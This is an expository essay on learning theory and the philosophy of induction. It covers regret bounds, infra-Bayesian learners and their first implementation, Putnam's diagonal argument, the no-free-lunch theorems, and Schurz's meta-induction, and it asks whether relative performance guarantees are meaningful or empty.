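A betting game shows how worst-case reasoning can help a learner facing a stronger opponent. Omega, an imaginary agent that is very good at prediction, has two yes-or-no questions and asks the bettor one of them. The answers are independent, and each is yes with probability one half. The bettor can answer yes or no, winning \$1.10 if correct and losing \$1 if wrong, or refuse to bet.

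A Bayesian bettor who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the bettor's mistakes will value a bet at

$$\tfrac12(1.10)-\tfrac12(1)=+0.05$$

and accept it. But Omega knows the true answers and can foresee what the bettor would say to each question. The bettor would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega asks one that the bettor will get wrong, so the bet is really worth

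$$\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1)=-0.475$$

A maximin bettor can leave open how Omega chooses. Its credal set contains every joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely. For any answers the bettor plans to give, one of these distributions has Omega ask a question the bettor will get wrong whenever there is one. The worst case is $-0.475$ for answering both questions and $-0.50$ for answering only one. Refusing is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so the bettor refuses. A Bayesian would refuse too if it had anticipated Omega's rule and included it in its prior.

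EXP3, an ordinary no-regret learner, also learns to refuse the losing bets if the game is repeated. It has three options (yes, no and refuse) and estimates the value of each only from the rounds in which it took that option. Both bets lose \$0.475 on average and refusing earns zero, so it learns to refuse. For $K$ options and losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound on EXP3's regret over $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. Here payoffs span \$2.10, so the learner loses at most about \$540 in expectation over 10,000 rounds and \$5,400 over a million. A bettor who never refused would lose about \$4,750 over 10,000 rounds and \$475,000 over a million.

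Hedge can fail in this game, even if it can also refuse to bet. Suppose Hedge sees the answer after every round and uses it to score all three options. When the learner says yes, Omega makes the answer no three times out of four, so "no" gets credit it wouldn't have earned if the learner had chosen it. Both bets then appear to be worth about 5 cents. The learner keeps betting and loses more than \$4,000 over 10,000 rounds. This doesn't contradict Hedge's regret bound, which assumes that the environment can't see the learner's current random draw.

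Betting is worthwhile if Omega can't see the draw. The payoffs of "yes" and "no" add up to 10 cents in every round, so the better option earns an average of at least 5 cents per round. By the earlier bound, Hedge then gains at least about \$340 over 10,000 rounds. A maximin bettor could also use a hidden coin, if its hypothesis ruled out Omega foreseeing the toss.

Kosoy and Pathak note that, with finitely many arms, the infra-Bayesian problem reduces to the ordinary adversarial one, and EXP3's success is an instance of this. If the environment obeys $M$, the maximin arm is a floor comparator with an expected reward of at least $V_M$ in every round, so the learner earns at least $T\,V_M$ minus its ordinary regret. The maximin bettor had the advantage of refusing from the first round, but only because it started with a suitable credal set. The infra-Bayesian theory adds most when there are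 too many actions to try one by one.

### How the promise shrinks

A learner's hypotheses can fall short of describing its environment to different degrees. Suppose that arm A's reward averages 0.6 regardless of past rounds, and arm B's reward each round is a binary digit of $\pi$ too far along for the learner to compute. An agent that could compute the digits would choose B whenever its reward was 1 and A otherwise, earning about 8,000 points over 10,000 rounds. Suppose also that the learner's regret to every hypothesis in its class is at most 167, which is EXP3's bound for two arms. The reward this bound guarantees depends on the most favourable true hypothesis in the class.

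| Most favourable true hypothesis | Maximin value | Guaranteed points |
|---|---|---|
| A averages at least 0.6 | 0.6 | 5,833 |
| A averages at least 0.4 | 0.4 | 3,833 |
| Rewards lie between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | – | no guarantee |

In the first row, the guarantee is useful even though the learner may finish more than 2,000 points behind the stronger agent. In the third row, a learner that always took the worst arm would satisfy the guarantee. Adding "rewards lie between 0 and 1" to any class ensures that at least one hypothesis is true, but that hypothesis guarantees no more than the lowest possible reward. By contrast, the hypothesis "refusing pays zero" was useful in the betting game because the other options could lose money.

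A hypothesis that is only slightly false can also weaken the learner's guarantee. If A averages 0.59, the hypothesis "at least 0.6" is false, and the learner must rely on the next true one. A class with thresholds one percentage point apart would limit this loss to 0.01 points a round.

A true hypothesis must hold after every possible history, so these guarantees don't protect a learner from a fatal first move. In the earlier example, "B never loses anything" is false because B loses once the learner has opened with A. That learner can have no regret relative to any true hypothesis and still lose 999 points that it could have avoided losing.

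### A market that learns which hypotheses are true

When there are many actions, a learner needs to use its hypotheses to predict the outcomes of those it hasn't tried. Appel and Kosoy's learner uses an estimator that works like a prediction market, an idea they trace in part to work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth. In each round, the estimator posts probabilities for the outcomes of every action, and the bettors bet against them. The estimator chooses these probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who profited reliably would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the posted probabilities can't keep violating a true hypothesis.

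Let $m$ be the posted distribution for the action taken, and let $q$ be the closest distribution to it in the hypothesis's credal set. Appel and Kosoy measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2=1-\sum_o\sqrt{q(o)\,m(o)}$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. After outcome $o$, the estimator multiplies the bettor's wealth by

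$$\sqrt{\frac{q(o)}{m(o)}}+D^2$$

Suppose the posted probability of heads is 0.5, but under the hypothesis it is at least 0.7. Then $q$ gives heads probability 0.7, and $D^2$ is about 0.021. The bettor's wealth grows by 20% after heads and shrinks by 20% after tails, which would be a fair bet if the posted probability were right. If the true probability of heads is 0.7, the bettor's expected gain is 8% a round, and it is larger if the probability is higher. Once the posted distribution is inside the credal set, $q$ equals $m$ and the bettor's wealth stops changing.

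Predictions consistent with every true hypothesis can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, but it may lead the learner to favour that arm too much. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the estimator overestimates rewards.

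With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% probability that the total squared distance between the posted distributions and any true hypothesis is at most about 12, regardless of the number of rounds. There is also a 99% probability that the total overestimation of rewards is at most about 470 points over 10,000 rounds.

To choose actions, the learner has to balance earning reward against finding out which hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy's *decision-estimation coefficient*, $\text{dec}(\varepsilon)$, measures how hard this is for a given class. Roughly, it is the shortfall in reward that the learner must risk when some hypotheses are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its current predictions, and its next action may not reveal which is true. Write $\beta$ for the bound on the total squared distance, $\alpha$ for the bound on overestimation, and $\delta$ for the probability that a bound fails.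 The regret is then at most

$$2T\,\text{dec}\!\left(\sqrt{\beta/T}\right)+\alpha+2T\delta$$

If $\text{dec}(\varepsilon)$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the first term is of order $\sqrt{\beta T}$. If it shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the term is of order $T^{3/4}$, apart from a factor that depends on $\beta$. Appel and Kosoy also prove that when $\text{dec}(\varepsilon)$ shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep its regret to every hypothesis below order $T^p$ for any $p<1$. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they largely settle which classes can be learned with regret of order $T^p$ for some $p<1$.

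One application is to environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, in which an adversary may choose each transition and reward from a credal set. The regret bound over $T$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below the largest possible regret, and so becomes useful, only after about 500,000 episodes.

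### When computing the best action is itself too hard

Appel and Kosoy set aside computing time, and their algorithms are not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak, in a preprint from October 2026, give the first efficient algorithm for a special case called linear robust bandits. Each arm is a point $x$ in a ball and each outcome is a point $y$ in another ball. The reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the *average* outcome of an arm must satisfy,

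$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

and the adversary may choose any distribution whose average does so. (A further condition rules out hypotheses whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes.) The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved their original rate of $T^{2/3}$ to this one.

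The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen. It picks the arm with the best score. The score is optimistic because it penalises outcomes far outside the ellipsoid as unlikely. The learner plays that arm until the running average of the outcomes strays too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only with $\log T$, and the regret between consecutive enlargements is at most of order $\sqrt T$. The adversary can avoid some outcomes forever, so the learner may never discover the full equations, but it doesn't need to know about outcomes that never occur.

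Three small generalisations each make the problem NP-hard: taking outcomes from a simplex instead of a ball, taking arms from a general polytope, or allowing products of arms and outcomes in the equations. In all three cases, even a learner that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the arm with the best worst case unless P = NP. In another example, finding that arm is easy but learning is hard. A learner with limited computing power may therefore have a true and useful hypothesis in its class without being able to achieve the reward that the hypothesis guarantees.

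### The first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent is built for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It needs a way to update credal sets, and conditioning each distribution in the set on the evidence in the usual way can make an agent abandon a good plan.

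For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, in unknown proportions. Ticket X pays 1 if the drawn ball is red or green, and ticket Y pays 1 if it is blue or green. Y's chance of paying is two thirds, while X's could be as low as one third, so a maximin agent chooses Y. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't green and conditions each possible distribution separately, X's worst-case chance is still one third, but Y's is zero because there may be no blue balls. The agent therefore switches to X, even though before the draw it would have rejected a plan to switch if the ball wasn't green.

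The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by adding to each distribution an offset equal to the expected payoff from the possibilities the evidence has ruled out. If there are $b$ blue balls, Y's value is $b/90$ plus an offset of $(60-b)/90$, which is two thirds for every $b$. X's worst case is still one third, so the agent keeps Y.

Aryal and colleagues first check that their agent exactly matches an ordinary Bayesian agent when both have the same single prior. They then test it on two arms whose reward probabilities may change each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. The second arm can fall at most 0.3 a round behind the first, whereas the first can fall 0.5 behind the second. The Bayesian baselines do worse in their worst case, but each baseline's prior puts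 all its probability on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm.

The agent is also tested on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which it can take one or both of two boxes. One box always contains \$1, and the other contains \$10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. When the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, taking only the second box is best, and the agent does so. This shows that the agent can handle an environment that responds to its policy, but the test involves no learning because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

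The most informative test has two arms that give 1 point with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves open whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that it is. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against a policy chosen with knowledge of the true world.

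| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, the arms differ by 0.4 points a round, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm 99 times. The Bayesian lost roughly 15 points a run on average to catastrophes, less than the infra-Bayesian agent gave up to avoid them.

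These results show that the method can run, but Aryal and colleagues didn't test it in a world much larger than the agent. They used small sets of hypotheses that covered every world they tested. They also note that their regret bounds remain linear in the number of rounds, so the agent lacks the kind of guarantee that Appel and Kosoy prove.

### Ignorance and hostility

A common objection to maximin is that it makes an agent act as if anything it doesn't understand were hostile. An agent that understood everything in a laboratory except one particle might take extreme precautions against that particle, as if it were an enemy. The agent's caution in safe worlds shows that this can be a real disadvantage.

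An infra-Bayesian learner can include favourable hypotheses in its class as well as cautious ones, so it doesn't have to treat everything it can't predict as hostile. If a favourable hypothesis is true, low regret requires the learner to earn close to what that hypothesis guarantees. In the example of the two arms with changing probabilities, always pulling the second arm earns 4,000 points over 10,000 rounds if that arm always yields a point with probability 0.4, even if the first always does so with probability 0.7. EXP3 would earn at least 6,833 points in that case, and it can't fall more than about 167 points below the guaranteed 4,000 in any allowed environment. A maximin guarantee over many rounds therefore doesn't require an agent to refuse to switch, although Aryal and colleagues defend their agent's refusal on the ground that an adversary might be setting a trap.

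The formal bound doesn't apply to the digits of $\pi$, which only look random, because "each digit is 1 with probability one half" isn't strictly true of them. But the earlier argument about indistinguishable forecasts still applies. If no efficient test can distinguish the digits from fair coin flips, an efficient learner earns about as much from them as from real coin flips, even though it can't compute the digits.

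A world more favorable than the learner's hypotheses can also cause problems, as *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows. In a version of its example with simple numbers, the learner loses 2 points on each rainy day and 1 point whenever it touches a hot stove, which has no effect on the weather. Each of its hypotheses limits the daily probability of rain to some range, and one allows any weather. The learner touches the stove every day as long as sunny and rainy days alternate, and stops permanently the first time they don't.

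Under any narrower range, this habit adds at most a few points of regret. If any weather is possible, someone who never touches the stove loses 2,000 points over 1,000 days in the worst case, when it rains every day. If the weather alternates, the learner loses the same total, 1,000 points to rain and 1,000 to burns, because the good weather offsets the burns. Its regret is therefore low for every hypothesis, although it burns its hand every day for nothing.

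More detailed hypotheses can rule out some of these habits. Suppose that it rains on exactly those days whose number isn't divisible by any square larger than 1, which is about 61% of days, and that a learner touches the stove as long as this pattern lasts. No finite-state model predicts the pattern, but a simple partial hypothesis comes close by saying that it never rains on days whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 and that any weather is possible on the others. Under this hypothesis, someone who avoids the stove loses at most about 1.33 points a day, while the learner could lose 2.22. If the class contains this hypothesis, a learner with this habit can't have low regret. A partial hypothesis can therefore protect a learner in an environment that no hypothesis in its class fully describes.

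One proposal for doing this in every environment with a few general hypotheses is to include hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything the learner doesn't understand. But a limit on the average over any fixed number of days eventually fails if runs of good and bad weather keep getting longer, like those of the doubling coin. A limit on the average over the learner's whole life doesn't work either, because the learner might have to spend much of that life testing it.

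A commenter on the post argues that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis favoured it, and that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may always have a reason to keep exploring. The commenter concedes that the regret bound alone doesn't prevent the burns. They also consider a stricter standard, requiring the learner's behaviour to converge to the best policy for the true hypothesis, but withdraw it because two partial hypotheses can be true at once and there may be no policy that is optimal for both.

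## The argument that only relative guarantees are meaningful

An infra-Bayesian learner needs at least one true hypothesis, and that hypothesis may guarantee very little. It's natural to want a guarantee without such conditions. According to one argument, nobody can have one, and we shouldn't ask a learner for more than low regret. The argument has three premises:

1. Without assumptions about the environment, no learner has a useful absolute guarantee.
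2. An absolute guarantee that rests on an assumption is itself relative to a class, because it covers only the environments that the assumption allows.
3. We can hold a learner only to what is available to it.

The argument's conclusion is that the only meaningful standard is a learner's performance relative to a class of methods it could have used. Of the three premises, the first rests mostly on theorems, and the other two are philosophical claims.

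### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2018) writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be specifying a "universal learning machine".

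The proof is short if the predictor always gives a definite answer. Take any program $p$ that reads the bits so far and predicts the next one. Build a sequence by running the program in each round and writing down the opposite of its prediction:

$$x_{t+1}\;=\;1-p(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

An environment can run the learner's program and output the opposite of each prediction, so the learner is wrong in every round. This procedure makes the sequence computable, so a second program can predict it perfectly. The environment needs hardly more computing power than the learner, since it only adds the step of flipping each answer.

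The resulting sequence can be very simple. If the program always guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program makes 1,000 errors in 1,000 rounds, even though the pattern is easy to predict.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a version of the argument for predictors that assign probabilities. In each round, the environment chooses a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, so the predictor's log loss is at least one bit per round. Against Laplace's rule, with ties going to heads, this produces the strictly alternating sequence of heads and tails.

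Teaching the predictor this sequence doesn't help for long, because the improved predictor is another program, with a bad sequence of its own. A Bayesian mixture over all computable predictors would learn every computable sequence, but Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute this mixture. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid the problem by enlarging the class to include probabilities that a program can only approximate from below. The mixture's probabilities for whole sequences then belong to the class, but its predictions for the next bit are ratios of these probabilities, and no program can approximate all of those ratios from below. Anyone using the mixture must also decide when to stop approximating and issue a forecast. Sterkenburg points out that if they use a computable rule to decide, the result is an ordinary program, which can't be universal.

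In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid used a similar construction to show that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose the event happens whenever the forecast is below one half, and doesn't happen otherwise. Then the forecasts below one half are all too low, and the rest are all too high, by at least one half.

Randomising weakens these results because the environment can no longer foresee each prediction. A learner that guesses by flipping a hidden coin will be right half the time in expectation, and no method can guarantee more. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a randomising forecaster can also be calibrated in the long run on every sequence. But calibration doesn't require much skill. A forecast of one half in every round is calibrated on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, though it doesn't reflect the alternating pattern.

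### Averages over all possible worlds

The diagonal argument shows that every predictor has a bad sequence, but some predictors might still be better than others overall. The no-free-lunch theorems, due mainly to David Wolpert, seem to rule this out. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 deterministic rules for guessing. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one.

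This is because any two different histories have a first day on which they differ. Up to then the guesser has seen the same data in both, so it makes the same guess that day, which is right in one history and wrong in the other. No two histories can therefore produce the same pattern of right and wrong guesses. There are as many patterns as histories, so every pattern occurs exactly once. The same proof works for any number of rounds. With 1,000 bits, every deterministic guesser makes 450 or fewer errors on less than one in 1,000 of the possible sequences.

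Wolpert proved similar results for classifying cases outside the training data. Machine learning researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, testing each method on data held back from training and picking the one that does best. Wolpert concluded that this has no more formal justification than picking the one that does worst. *Statistical Learning Theory* illustrates the idea with a graph of classifiers' performance across all possible distributions, in which the area under every curve is the same. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who use different learning algorithms, and concludes that we have no a priori basis for preferring either scientist's hypothesis.

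These conclusions depend on averaging uniformly over all sequences, which amounts to treating the bits as flips of a fair coin. Past bits then carry no information about future ones, so it is hardly surprising that all methods are equally good. Wolpert replies that the theorems also hold if we average uniformly over all probability distributions on worlds. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) objects that this still assumes a uniform distribution, just one level up.

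Schurz's objection is right, because an average that treats all distributions over whole sequences alike gives every sequence the same probability. But his example, a uniform average over the possible biases of a coin, doesn't establish this. That average gives two heads in a row a probability of one third, whereas a fair coin gives one quarter. It is the prior behind Laplace's rule, which learns from data.

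Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert has to justify the uniform average and hasn't. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't depend on that average. For any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The diagonal argument proves one version of this claim.

A uniform average can also help to prove such a claim, even if nobody believes that all labellings are equally likely. Suppose all cases are equally common and the learner sees the correct labels of at most half of them. Averaged over every possible labelling, the learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong, so its average error rate over all cases is at least one quarter. Some labelling must therefore give it an error rate of at least one quarter, while an algorithm that always outputs that labelling makes no errors.

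Regret bounds are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for each of 1,000 bits and loses the distance between that probability and the outcome. Averaged over all sequences, every forecaster loses 500. A forecaster that uses Hedge to combine "always 0" and "always 1" loses at most about 519 on any sequence, because one of these two is right at least half the time. On a sequence of all ones it loses at most about 19. Its low losses on lopsided sequences are offset by losses slightly above 500 on many balanced ones.

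The limit of 519 is an absolute guarantee that holds for every sequence. Always forecasting one half does slightly better, with a loss of exactly 500. Schurz notes that this constant forecast always has a success rate of one half, whereas induction's success rate is zero on some sequences.

How useful such a guarantee is depends on the payoffs. A defender of the first premise can reply that it is of no use to a forecaster, but a gambler who can refuse every bet can guarantee never to lose money, and the maximin value of a game can be high. These guarantees assume something about the rules, such as that refusing costs nothing, but nothing about how the environment behaves within those rules, so a stronger opponent can't defeat them by outwitting the learner. The first premise is therefore true of predicting arbitrary bits but not of decisions in general.

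### Assuming a class and competing with it

If one of 1,000 experts is perfect, a learner that follows the majority of the experts that have not yet been wrong makes at most nine mistakes. According to the second premise, this guarantee is really relative because it depends on the choice of experts.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account of machine learning gives some support to this argument. Many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. The model is a set of hypotheses chosen by the user, and the theory justifies the algorithms' results relative to it. This is how learning theory can give a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite despite the no-free-lunch theorems. The user supplies the assumptions separately for each problem, so a single algorithm doesn't need a fixed bias that suits every world.

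A guarantee can be relative to a class of worlds or a class of methods. Sterkenburg calls the first reliability, which means succeeding in every world in the class, and the second optimality, which means doing about as well as every method in the class. A reliability guarantee is useful only if the real world belongs to the class, whereas an optimality guarantee needs only a list of methods. Restricting the methods to computable ones seems reasonable, but restricting the world in the same way is a much stronger assumption. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, isn't "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

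A Bayesian mixture over a countable class has both an absolute and a relative guarantee. If one of its hypotheses generates the data, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. That absolute guarantee is lost when the class leaves out the truth, but the mixture's log loss still stays within a constant of each hypothesis's loss.

Having the true hypothesis in the class is also different from having a good comparator. If the data come from a fair coin, a learner that has the true hypothesis still loses one bit per flip, and no learner can expect to do better. The rule "the next flip will match the last one" isn't quite true of the coin whose runs keep doubling in length, but it is almost never wrong.

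A defender of the argument can accept this distinction but reply that someone still has to choose the class in both cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the choice can at least be local. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accepts that every inductive inference needs some assumption but denies that they must all share one. A scientist can then defend the model used for one problem without showing that nature is uniform in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this may lead to a regress, because each local assumption needs its own justification.

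The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants to answer a complete sceptic. For most other purposes, an absolute guarantee can be meaningful if there is good evidence for the assumption behind it. A casino that has tested its dice can reasonably assume they are fair and then work out its expected profit without comparing itself to other casinos.

### From Reichenbach's rule to meta-induction

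The fullest philosophical defence of relative guarantees comes from attempts to solve David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that logic can't show that the future will resemble the past, since there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't. Experience can't show it either, because anyone who argues from experience already assumes it. Schurz illustrates the circularity with counter-induction, which predicts the opposite of what induction predicts. Counter-induction has failed so far, so by its own standard it should succeed in future.

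In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach proposed a pragmatic justification of induction that doesn't require induction to be reliable. His "straight rule" estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. If the frequency converges to a limit, the rule will find it, and if there is no limit, no method can find one. The rule therefore succeeds if any method does.

Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, credits Reichenbach with first thinking of justification in relative terms, but notes that his argument seems to prove both too much and too little. It proves too much because infinitely many other rules converge to the same limits, including one that always estimates 90% for the first million rounds and then switches to the straight rule. It proves too little because a sequence can be predictable without having a limiting frequency, as with the tosses of the coin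 whose runs keep doubling in length.

Reichenbach replied that if some other method predicts well, its success rate is also a frequency that induction can detect. He never worked out precisely how a single rule could apply to both events and methods. Gerhard Schurz's solution separates the two levels. Object-induction predicts events from past events, while meta-induction uses the track records of a pool of methods to combine their predictions.

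Schurz's preferred version gives each method a weight of $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is its total success so far, and then forecasts the weighted average of their predictions. This is essentially Hedge, except that it averages predictions instead of choosing one at random. With $m$ methods and $n$ rounds, the learning rate is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln m/(n+1)}$. For a convex loss between 0 and 1, the meta-inductivist's average success per round falls short of the best method's by at most

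$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

With ten methods, this is about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. The constant is larger than in the earlier bound for Hedge because the learner doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance. Copying whichever method has been best so far gives no such guarantee, because the learner's success rate can fall to zero if methods fail whenever the learner copies them.

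The bound holds for every sequence of events, so it avoids the objection that defeated Reichenbach. Schurz allows that a clairvoyant might predict better than science, but if the clairvoyant's forecasts are available, the meta-inductivist will learn to follow them. The second step of his argument is the empirical claim that scientific induction has a better record than divination or astrology, so meta-induction now favours it. Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the mathematical proof that meta-induction is optimal doesn't depend on the past success of induction.

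If the predictions must be definite answers, the learner can no longer average, and the diagonal argument applies again. Schurz avoids relying on randomising because it works only if events are independent of the learner's random draws, which can't be assumed when answering Hume. He imagines a group of $k$ meta-inductivists who divide their answers in proportion to the weights. The group's average success has nearly the same guarantee, with an extra shortfall of at most $1/(2k)$ per round, which is 0.01 for a group of 50. But the guarantee covers only the average, so an environment could still make one particular member wrong every time. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers it more natural to let a single forecaster state probabilities and to score those directly.

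### What meta-induction justifies

Sterkenburg concludes that Schurz's argument, if it succeeds, arguably brings us closer to a justification of induction than any previous argument, but he adds several qualifications. One is that induction's record must be much better than those of its rivals. Suppose there are 1,000 other methods, and induction makes 50 fewer errors than each over 10,000 rounds. Schurz's formula then gives induction only about 4% of the total weight. If all its rivals predict the opposite of what it predicts, the meta-inductivist will side almost entirely with them. If induction makes 200 fewer errors, its share exceeds 99.9%. Whether science has such a large lead is an empirical question.

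Sterkenburg also points out that the argument justifies following induction only for now, because the meta-inductivist will eventually switch to another method if it starts to predict better. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) responds with an extended method that is meant to justify general conclusions as well as the next prediction. In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) also challenges the step from meta-induction to object-induction.

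The result also depends on which methods are in the pool. Schurz includes only methods whose predictions and track records the learner can access, and says that inaccessible methods are irrelevant, which is the third premise of the argument. It seems fair not to blame a learner for failing to use a method it could not access.

However, it isn't obvious which methods count as accessible. Suppose the pool for 1,000 rounds contained every possible list of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. One of these lists would be right every time. But for every list with "yes" next, another list has the same record so far and "no" next. The meta-inductivist would therefore forecast one half in every round. The formula would allow a shortfall of 1.47 per round, but the shortfall can never exceed 1.

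Schurz answers that people have limited cognitive resources and can keep track of only a finite number of methods. The pool of methods may grow over time, provided it grows more slowly than exponentially. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that the justification needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. A sceptic can always propose another method, and a good result against the old pool won't show that the learner was right to ignore the new method.

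A more basic problem is that a computable learner can't compete with every computable predictor. By the diagonal argument, one of those predictors is always right on the sequence that defeats the learner. The learner could have run that predictor instead of its own program if someone had given it the code. So if "available" means "something the learner could have run", a computable learner can't meet even the relative standard. The comparison class has to be narrower, and the learner's abilities alone don't determine how much narrower.

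Sterkenburg describes an optimality justification as guaranteed success "whenever success can be achieved at all". That holds only if "at all" means "by some method in the pool". A simple program outside the pool may succeed in a world where the meta-inductivist and every method it can consult fail. Schurz accepts that an optimal method may be only "the best of a bad lot", and that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods in its pool. He recommends applying meta-induction to whatever methods one has while continuing to look for better ones.

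A learner whose choices affect its environment may do badly even when a method in its pool succeeds. Schurz extends meta-induction to choices between actions, arguing that choosing an action is like predicting that it will be the most successful. But a learner that always defects against Tit-for-Tat does as well as the best single action would have done against the moves Tit-for-Tat actually made, and still earns far less than it would have by always cooperating.

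The third premise is therefore more plausible as a rule for judging learners than as an account of which guarantees are meaningful. If the best available method for predicting storms is wrong 49% of the time, we can't blame a forecaster for being wrong about as often. But a captain deciding whether to sail still needs to know how often the forecasts are wrong.

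## The argument that relative guarantees become empty

The captain wants to know the forecaster's actual error rate, and a relative guarantee doesn't limit it unless something is known about the comparators. This makes it tempting to call such a guarantee empty when the learner is outmatched. The charge of emptiness can mean three different things:

1. The guarantee allows results no better than a trivial baseline, such as coin-flipping.
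2. A learner that knows nothing about its environment can satisfy it.
3. It depends on a reference class that nobody has justified.

One of these objections can apply to a guarantee without the others applying. For example, a learner that runs Hedge over 1,000 experts starts with no information about its environment, but if one expert is excellent, the learner's guaranteed performance is far better than random guessing.

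The most direct argument that relative guarantees become empty starts from the premise that they ensure only that the learner does nearly as well as its best comparator. The second premise is that when the environment outmatches the learner and its whole class, the best comparator does no better than the baseline. It follows that the guarantee ensures nothing beyond the baseline. The argument is valid and its first premise is true by definition, so its soundness depends on whether outmatched comparators really do no better than the baseline.

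### Learning without simulating

Learning about a process doesn't always require simulating it. This matters because the usual reason for thinking that relative guarantees become empty is that a learner can't simulate a process that needs more computation than the learner has. Suppose an environment shows the learner a series of graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them, and gives each graph a number. The learner has two hypotheses about the number. It may be the fewest colours needed to paint the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, or the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other. Both are NP-hard to compute, so neither hypothesis is much use for simulating the environment on large graphs. But the learner can tell them apart using a ring of five points, which needs three colours but has only two points in its largest group.

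How hard a class is to learn therefore depends on the class as a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute. The example assumes that the exact rule is already on the list, which nobody can ensure for the real universe. This is a good reason to expect realizability to fail, but it doesn't show that every comparator predicts no better than a coin flip. A class can omit the truth and still contain a useful approximation. Even in the example, a learner that has identified the colouring rule can't compute the number of colours needed for most large graphs, but it can quickly check whether two are enough, and it predicts correctly whenever they are.

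An environment can also be predictable on some rounds and not on others. For example, it might pick two random 1,000-bit primes, output their product as 2,000 bits, and then output the primes in turn. As far as anyone knows, no efficient method can factor such a product, so no practical comparator can work out the first prime in advance. Once the first prime has appeared, a comparator can compute the second by division. A comparator that assigns probability one half to each of the first 3,000 bits and then divides loses 3,000 bits, while assigning one half to every bit loses 4,000. A Bayesian mixture of 1,000 equally weighted comparators that includes this one loses at most about 3,010.

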